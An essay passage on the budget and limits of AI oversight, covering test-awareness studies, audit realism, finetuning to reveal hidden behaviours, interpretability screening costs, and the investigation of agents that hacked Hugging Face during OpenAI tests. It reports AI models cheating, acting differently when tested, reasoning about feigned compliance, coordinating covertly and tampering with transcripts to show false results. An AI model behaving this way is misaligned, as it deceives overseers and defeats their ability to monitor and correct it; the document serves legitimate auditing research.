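Running more test conversations helps only if the model at least sometimes behaves in the audit as it does elsewhere. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of ordinary conversations but never when it detects a test. If it detects none of the auditor's tests, about 300 conversations give a 95% chance of seeing the misbehaviour. If it detects 90% of them, the auditor needs about 3,000 for the same chance, and if it detects all of them, no number is enough.

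A small experiment suggests that some current models behave differently when the prompt signals a test. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in a situation that tempted it to cheat on a task. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began by announcing a benchmark "that measures agent behaviour". For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line changed the rate only from 57% to 53%. Fable 5.2 also cheated far less than other models on a larger set of such traps, but it did cheat on an ordinary programming task with flawed scoring. peralice calls these results very tentative, and the added line was tested in only one situation.

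Tests can also make models look less safe than they are. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied how six models respond to warnings and restrictions during long tasks. All six did worse in safety tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for substantially improved or worsened its performance, depending on whether the stated purpose was correct.

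These findings may be compatible with peralice's, because the line added for Fable 5.2 announced a benchmark and also mentioned that behaviour was being tested. If so, the purpose a model infers matters, and auditors cannot correct for its awareness of being tested just by assuming that its true behaviour is worse.

One response is to make tests more realistic. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave Petri real system prompts, tool definitions and code to build its tests from. A language model then compared each test with a real coding session and guessed which was real. It mistook the test for the real session 4.6% of the time without these resources and 32.8% with them, where 50% would mean it could not tell them apart. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did not cheat significantly more or less in the more realistic tests. That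 is mildly reassuring about this model, but most of the tests were still recognisable as tests.

Some situations look like tests however realistic the details are. In a scenario where the model could prevent its own shutdown, the figure stayed near 0% when real materials were added. Rewriting the scenario raised it to 15.0%, and adding the materials to the new version raised it to 19.3%. The judge also tended to see real conversations involving harmful requests as tests. Convincing tests are therefore hardest to make for the high-stakes situations that concern auditors most.

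Auditors can also read the model's written reasoning. In one of Treutlein and colleagues' tests, a saboteur refused an unauthorised request, which looked like good behaviour. In its reasoning, it stated a hidden goal of sabotage and considered whether refusing would earn it more trust if the request was a test. But Kissane and colleagues warn that a model can act on a suspicion without writing it down. More broadly, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models before release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that let monitors catch misbehaviour are weakening.

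An auditor can also test for hidden behaviour without finding the situation that triggers it. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, trained models to misbehave only when the prompt indicated that nobody would review their replies. Ten kinds of leading prompt failed to distinguish these models from harmless ones. They then trained both kinds of model on open examples of the bad behaviour, letting only a small fraction of the adjustable weights change. With 5% of the weights, the models that already had the behaviour learned it faster than the harmless ones.

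The method also worked on natural behaviours. An earlier large search had found prompts that make the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B falsely claim to have run code, but none that make it lash out in anger or recommend hard drugs. When Kane and colleagues trained 5% of the adjustable weights, the model showed 64% as much of this false reporting as when they trained all of them. For anger and drug recommendations, the figure was 0%.

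The auditor still has to suspect a particular behaviour and write examples of it, but does not need to know what triggers it. The method also requires harmless models or unrelated behaviours for comparison. Kane and colleagues have not yet tested it against other methods in a realistic audit.

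## How much investigation does oversight need?

Regulators, company safety teams and outside auditors use verdicts about models to decide, for example, which features to study further, how to prevent a repeat of an incident, or whether to release a model. How much investigation a verdict needs depends on how much harm a mistake would do, what kind of claim the verdict makes, and whether another check would catch the mistake in time.

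### From the decision to the budget

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose a wrong label in a public catalogue of features wastes $10 of a researcher's time, and 30% of labels made with little investigation are wrong. The expected loss is $3 per label, so spending $50 to check each one would cost more than it saves. Now suppose there is a 1% chance that a model has a hidden fault that would do $100 million of damage after release. The expected loss is $1 million, and an investigation that finds half of such faults is worth up to $500,000.

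Other safeguards reduce that value. If monitoring after release would catch 80% of the faults in time, including 80% of those the investigation would find, the investigation is worth only $100,000. It is worth less if both tend to find the same obvious faults, and more if monitoring mostly catches faults the investigation would miss.

Nobody knows these probabilities for a real model, and some harms have no sensible price. Still, the kind of claim gives some guidance about where to spend effort:

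- **Screening many components.** A few wrong labels matter little. The main risk is that the screen misses the components that matter.
- **Explaining one incident.** Investigators know that something happened and can work backwards from it, but they need records complete enough to include the main events.
- **Declaring a model safe.** The claim covers everything the model might do in use, so a single counterexample can refute it and passing tests can only limit how common failures are.

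### What a cheap screen misses

Suppose 100 of the million features in an SAE are involved in deception, and an auditor wants to find them. A language model labels and evaluates every feature for $0.0235 each, as Chen and colleagues estimated, and flags those whose labels suggest deception. Researchers then study each flagged feature in depth.

Apart from the price of a label, all the numbers are hypothetical. In the original plan, the screen flags 70% of the relevant features and 1% of the others. The deep study costs $50 per feature, recognises 90% of the relevant ones and wrongly accepts one in 1,000 of the others. The auditor could improve this plan in two ways:

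- A deeper study costs $100 per feature, recognises 99% of the relevant ones and wrongly accepts one in 10,000 of the others.
- A wider screen flags 90% of the relevant features, but also 2% of the others.

| | Original plan | Deeper study | Wider screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant features flagged | 70 | 70 | 90 |
| Other features flagged | 9,999 | 9,999 | 19,998 |
| Relevant features found in the end | 63 | 69 | 81 |
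| False alarms left | 10 | 1 | 20 |
| Total cost | $527,000 | $1.03 million | $1.03 million |

Deep study is very good at removing false alarms, but it cannot recover the 30 relevant features that the original screen missed, because nobody studies them. The recall of the whole process is the screen's recall multiplied by the deep study's, or 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63. Even a perfect deep study could only raise it to 0.70. For the same money, the wider screen finds 12 more relevant features than the deeper study, but it also produces 19 more false alarms.

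Some concepts may have no feature to flag. Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of the London boroughs that Claude 3 Sonnet could list. If the same were true of concepts related to deception, the original plan would find only about 38% of them.

Measuring the screen's recall is also expensive. In the original plan, about one in 33,000 unflagged features is relevant, so researchers would need about 99,000 deep studies, costing nearly $5 million, to have a 95% chance of finding even one by random checks. A cheaper test is to run the screen on features whose roles researchers already know. If it flags 35 out of 50, its recall is probably between 55% and 82%. But known features may be easier to label than unknown ones, which would make the estimate too high.

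### One real budget

In July 2026, AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt went to OpenAI's offices to investigate the agents' behaviour, and they describe how they did so in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a research group that assesses risks from AI, and Greenblatt is chief scientist at Redwood Research.

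The three spent six days on site and used about $400,000 in API credits, which OpenAI provided free. They took no other payment. The credits paid for AI agents to analyse about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and 1.2 million entries from a message board that the agents under investigation had used. The total comes to roughly $300 per transcript, and would pay for about 17 million feature labels at $0.0235 each.

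OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions in advance. These asked about which models took part, their instructions, their actions and reasoning, whether they hid what they did or worked together, and whether the test itself contributed. The investigation covered 26 June to 13 July, but related activity began earlier and continued later.

OpenAI originally planned a single two-day visit but invited the team back twice:

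| Visit | Evidence | Findings at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 30–31 July | About 285 selected transcripts; the full message data arrived late on the last day | Too uncertain for confident conclusions |
| 5–6 August | The same transcripts, with more time to decode and trace messages | A better account of the agents' reasoning, but great uncertainty about how sophisticated their coordination was |
| 15–16 August | About 1,300 transcripts | A detailed account of who coordinated the work, what the main projects were and how agents tampered with records |

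The extra visits changed the findings substantially. In a post about the investigation, Greenblatt writes that the team's understanding of the agents' aims "shifted greatly" on the third visit, and that they understood many of the key points only on its final day. For example, the investigators had thought that "PHASEONE" in the agents' messages meant a stage of a joint project, but it was the name of an agent that coordinated much of the work. This correction resembles the overturned labels for neurons. The investigators had also assumed, without being sure, that each name on the message board belonged to one agent, and tracing the messages showed that it usually did.

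More complete data probably mattered more than extra time. On the second visit, the team had more time but mostly the same data, and still did not discover the main structure of the agents' projects. The third visit added both time and far more data, so it does not completely separate the two effects.

The investigators also measured how much they were missing. During the second visit, they randomly sampled 100 messages, 15 of which concerned the attack, and found the senders of only three of those 15 in their transcripts. OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample and traced about a quarter. With the final dataset, the team identified the likely sender for 99 of 100 messages, which is compatible with up to about 5% of messages coming from agents outside the dataset.

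### What the investigators could not establish

The investigation also shows how a screen limits what deeper study can find. Wijk and colleagues had a language model search every transcript for particular behaviours. An early search for deception missed some agents that had made their transcripts show false results for commands. The team discovered this in follow-up work and added a search for tampering, which led them to 96 affected transcripts. This search also missed cases they knew about, so they expect the true number to be somewhat higher. They found only small, obvious tests of the technique, and could not rule out subtler tampering.

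The results also depended on how a search was worded. A search with a narrow definition showed that at least 20% of agents were interested in tampering with their transcripts, while looser definitions that included some other forms of cheating gave estimates of around 50%.

The team had to rely heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had powered about 5% of the agents in the incident. Sol's analysis ran to well over a thousand pages and contained errors, including nonexistent differences between two datasets. In one case, it failed to make clear that an agent's behaviour was malicious and deceptive. A second analysis agent reviewed this account and suggested that it might have made the behaviour sound too concerning. A second analyst therefore may not correct a bias, especially if both analysts use similar models. The investigators saw no sign that Sol had lied to them, but were not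 confident that they would have noticed.

More computing power would not have solved all of these problems. OpenAI raised the team's rate limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens per minute, but the investigators still had no time to read much of the analysis from three of their twelve final searches.

They also could not run the internal model behind about 95% of the agents, which OpenAI says it had withdrawn from its own researchers as well. So they could study what the agents did and wrote, but not how the main model would have behaved under different conditions. For example, they concluded that the test contributed to the misbehaviour because many of its tasks were impossible, but they could not check this directly by running the model on solvable tasks to see whether it still misbehaved.

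The agreed scope excluded other questions, including whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, how the behaviour arose in training, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how well OpenAI's safeguards worked. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, METR thinks a thorough investigation should establish which models were involved, under what conditions the incident occurred and what safeguards were active.

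### Were the terms acceptable?

Jackson and Ford (2026), in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem*, credit OpenAI for inviting outsiders but call the arrangement inadequate. They point to the small team, the short time, the late arrival of fuller data and the restricted dates. They object mainly that a company with a stake in the result chose the investigators and decided what they saw.

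The news site Platformer notes in OpenAI's defence that no rule required the company to publish so much detail, and that it also gave outsiders access voluntarily. The investigators praised the staff's openness and said the exercise set an excellent precedent. OpenAI could redact non-public information, but they report that it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they describe in the text. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says the company also hired outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to validate its key findings.

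The size of the team is easier to fix than the company's control over access. OpenAI did extend the visits and provide more data when the first results were incomplete. Wijk and colleagues say they were aware that their report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction. They stand by their conclusions, but even honest investigators have a reason to soften criticism when they depend on a company's goodwill.

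### Declaring a model safe

People investigating an incident can start from a known event, but people judging whether a model is safe may have no such event to start from. Suppose 30,000 realistic tests reveal no serious failure. By the rule of three, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is one in 10,000. A model that has ten million conversations a day could still fail in 1,000 of them. The limit assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the model does not behave differently when a conversation looks like a test.

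Outside reviews of safety claims can be much lighter than the Hugging Face investigation. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their review for METR "relatively lightweight". They worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company could veto publication or redact any part. It redacted nothing, and METR did not change its conclusions during the publication process. A review like this can test whether the company's argument follows from its evidence, but is poorly placed to find evidence the company missed or left out.

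Both companies have since promised outside evaluators more access. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors, including METR and Goodfire, an interpretability company. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of a promise by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to give evaluators the same access as employees.

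### What the rules ask for

The EU AI Act requires companies that provide high-risk AI systems to file technical documentation. Mahale quotes the relevant provisions from the July 2026 version. The documentation must describe "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms" and assess the technical measures needed to help people interpret the system's outputs. A separate article gives people affected by certain automated decisions a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role.

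None of these provisions specifies how many tests an explanation must pass or whether a second analyst must reach the same answer. They also do not mention circuits or features, so a company could presumably describe a system's logic without mechanistic interpretability. If the company files a circuit as evidence, Mahale's filing criterion would add a test of whether other reasonable analyses lead to the same claim.

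The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI models is more specific about resources. Its 2025 chapter on safety and security asks companies to give evaluation teams adequate staff, computing power and time, with the time in proportion to the risk and the method. It suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, over three times as long as the team spent at OpenAI, though this guideline is for evaluations of models rather than investigations of incidents.

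A California law, SB 53, requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents. Goyal and colleagues note that the Hugging Face incident did not trigger this requirement, because the law narrowly defines such incidents as those involving death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation. An incident can therefore justify a large investigation without meeting the legal threshold for a report.

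### How far can oversight rest on interpretability?

In his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, hoped that researchers would one day be able to examine a model with something like a brain scan. The scan would have a high probability of revealing problems such as a tendency to lie or seek power. He argued that interpretability could then provide a check on a model that does not rely on its behaviour alone.

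In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, doubts that interpretability will provide such high assurance. Current tools make errors and miss parts of what a model computes, so finding no sign of deception is weak evidence that there is none. He also doubts that other methods will be highly reliable, and recommends using interpretability as one of several layers of defence.

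The two positions require different evidence. A test used alone to clear a model needs high recall, even for faults nobody has thought of. A test used as one of several can be useful with much lower recall if it catches faults the others miss. Suppose interpretability misses 30% of dangerous faults and a behavioural test also misses 30%. If their misses are independent, only 9% of faults escape both. If both miss the same faults, 30% escape, the same as with either test alone.

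The evidence so far fits Nanda's position better. In AuditBench, tools that used the models' internals helped find some planted behaviours but not others, and were no help overall on the models that were best at hiding their behaviours. These results support using several methods, but not treating a clean interpretability result as proof of safety. They don't rule out the better tools Amodei hopes for.

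The Hugging Face investigation relied on the agents' messages and written reasoning. Greenblatt warns that future models may do nearly all of their reasoning in their activations instead. Investigators would then learn much less from transcripts and would need interpretability more, whether or not it had become reliable enough.

In November 2026, Hu and colleagues called for explicit rules of inference. They propose that researchers treat even the choice of what to study, such as a neuron or a circuit, as a hypothesis to test. Researchers would then establish, in order, whether the model uses the information they found, what role a component plays, how several roles fit together, and what stays the same across training runs or other conditions. At every stage, they would ask how much the answer depends on the method of measurement. A study can cover only some of these questions, and later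 results may send researchers back to an earlier one.

One of their examples from neuroscience shows why the arrangement of components needs its own tests. In mice preparing to move, activity in a particular area on both sides of the brain predicts the coming movement. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity soon recovered. When they silenced both, it did not recover before the movement was due. Together, these results suggested that either side could maintain the plan and help restore it in the other, which silencing one side alone would not have revealed.

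These rules help an overseer see which step of an argument lacks evidence. They don't specify how much evidence is enough or how much investigation to do, so the overseer still has to decide how reliable each step needs to be.

### Registering claims and budgets beforehand

Researchers can prevent some errors by recording their plans before they see the results. Mahale registered the settings, decision rules and thresholds for the circuit study, and drafted two abstracts, one for each possible outcome. Mahale recorded any later change in a log whose entries could not be deleted, and noted whether the decision came before or after seeing the result it affected. This makes it harder to choose whichever analysis gives the most striking answer.

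Registering a plan does not ensure that it is good. Mahale's registered rule for discarding poor circuits removed 78% of the results from one performance measure and only 0.3% from another, so the second measure accounted for over half of the remaining claims. Mahale had disclosed the imbalance in advance, so readers could take it into account.

He et al. registered their claims about circuits with the number of trials they expected each certificate to need, and most of these predictions were accurate. An overseer could use such forecasts to approve a budget, or to see early that a claim is too close to its threshold to settle. Forecasting works best for a precise claim that researchers can test repeatedly under the same conditions.

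Goyal and colleagues cite "audit cards", a standard way of recording details of an evaluation, including what access the auditors had. Their own results on how access, data and computing power can substitute for one another could help auditors and companies negotiate before an audit begins. For example, if a company refuses access to a model's internals, they could ask whether more data would make up for it.

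A fixed budget can do harm when investigating an incident. If OpenAI and the investigators had kept to the original two days, the report would have missed many of its main findings. A better plan would register the questions, the first budget, and a rule for extending it. One possible rule is to keep requesting data until investigators can identify the senders of at least 95 of 100 randomly chosen messages. Under this rule, the team would have continued after the second visit and could have stopped requesting transcripts after the third. They would still have needed time to check what the transcripts meant, because investigators, or the AI agents helping them, can misread even complete records.
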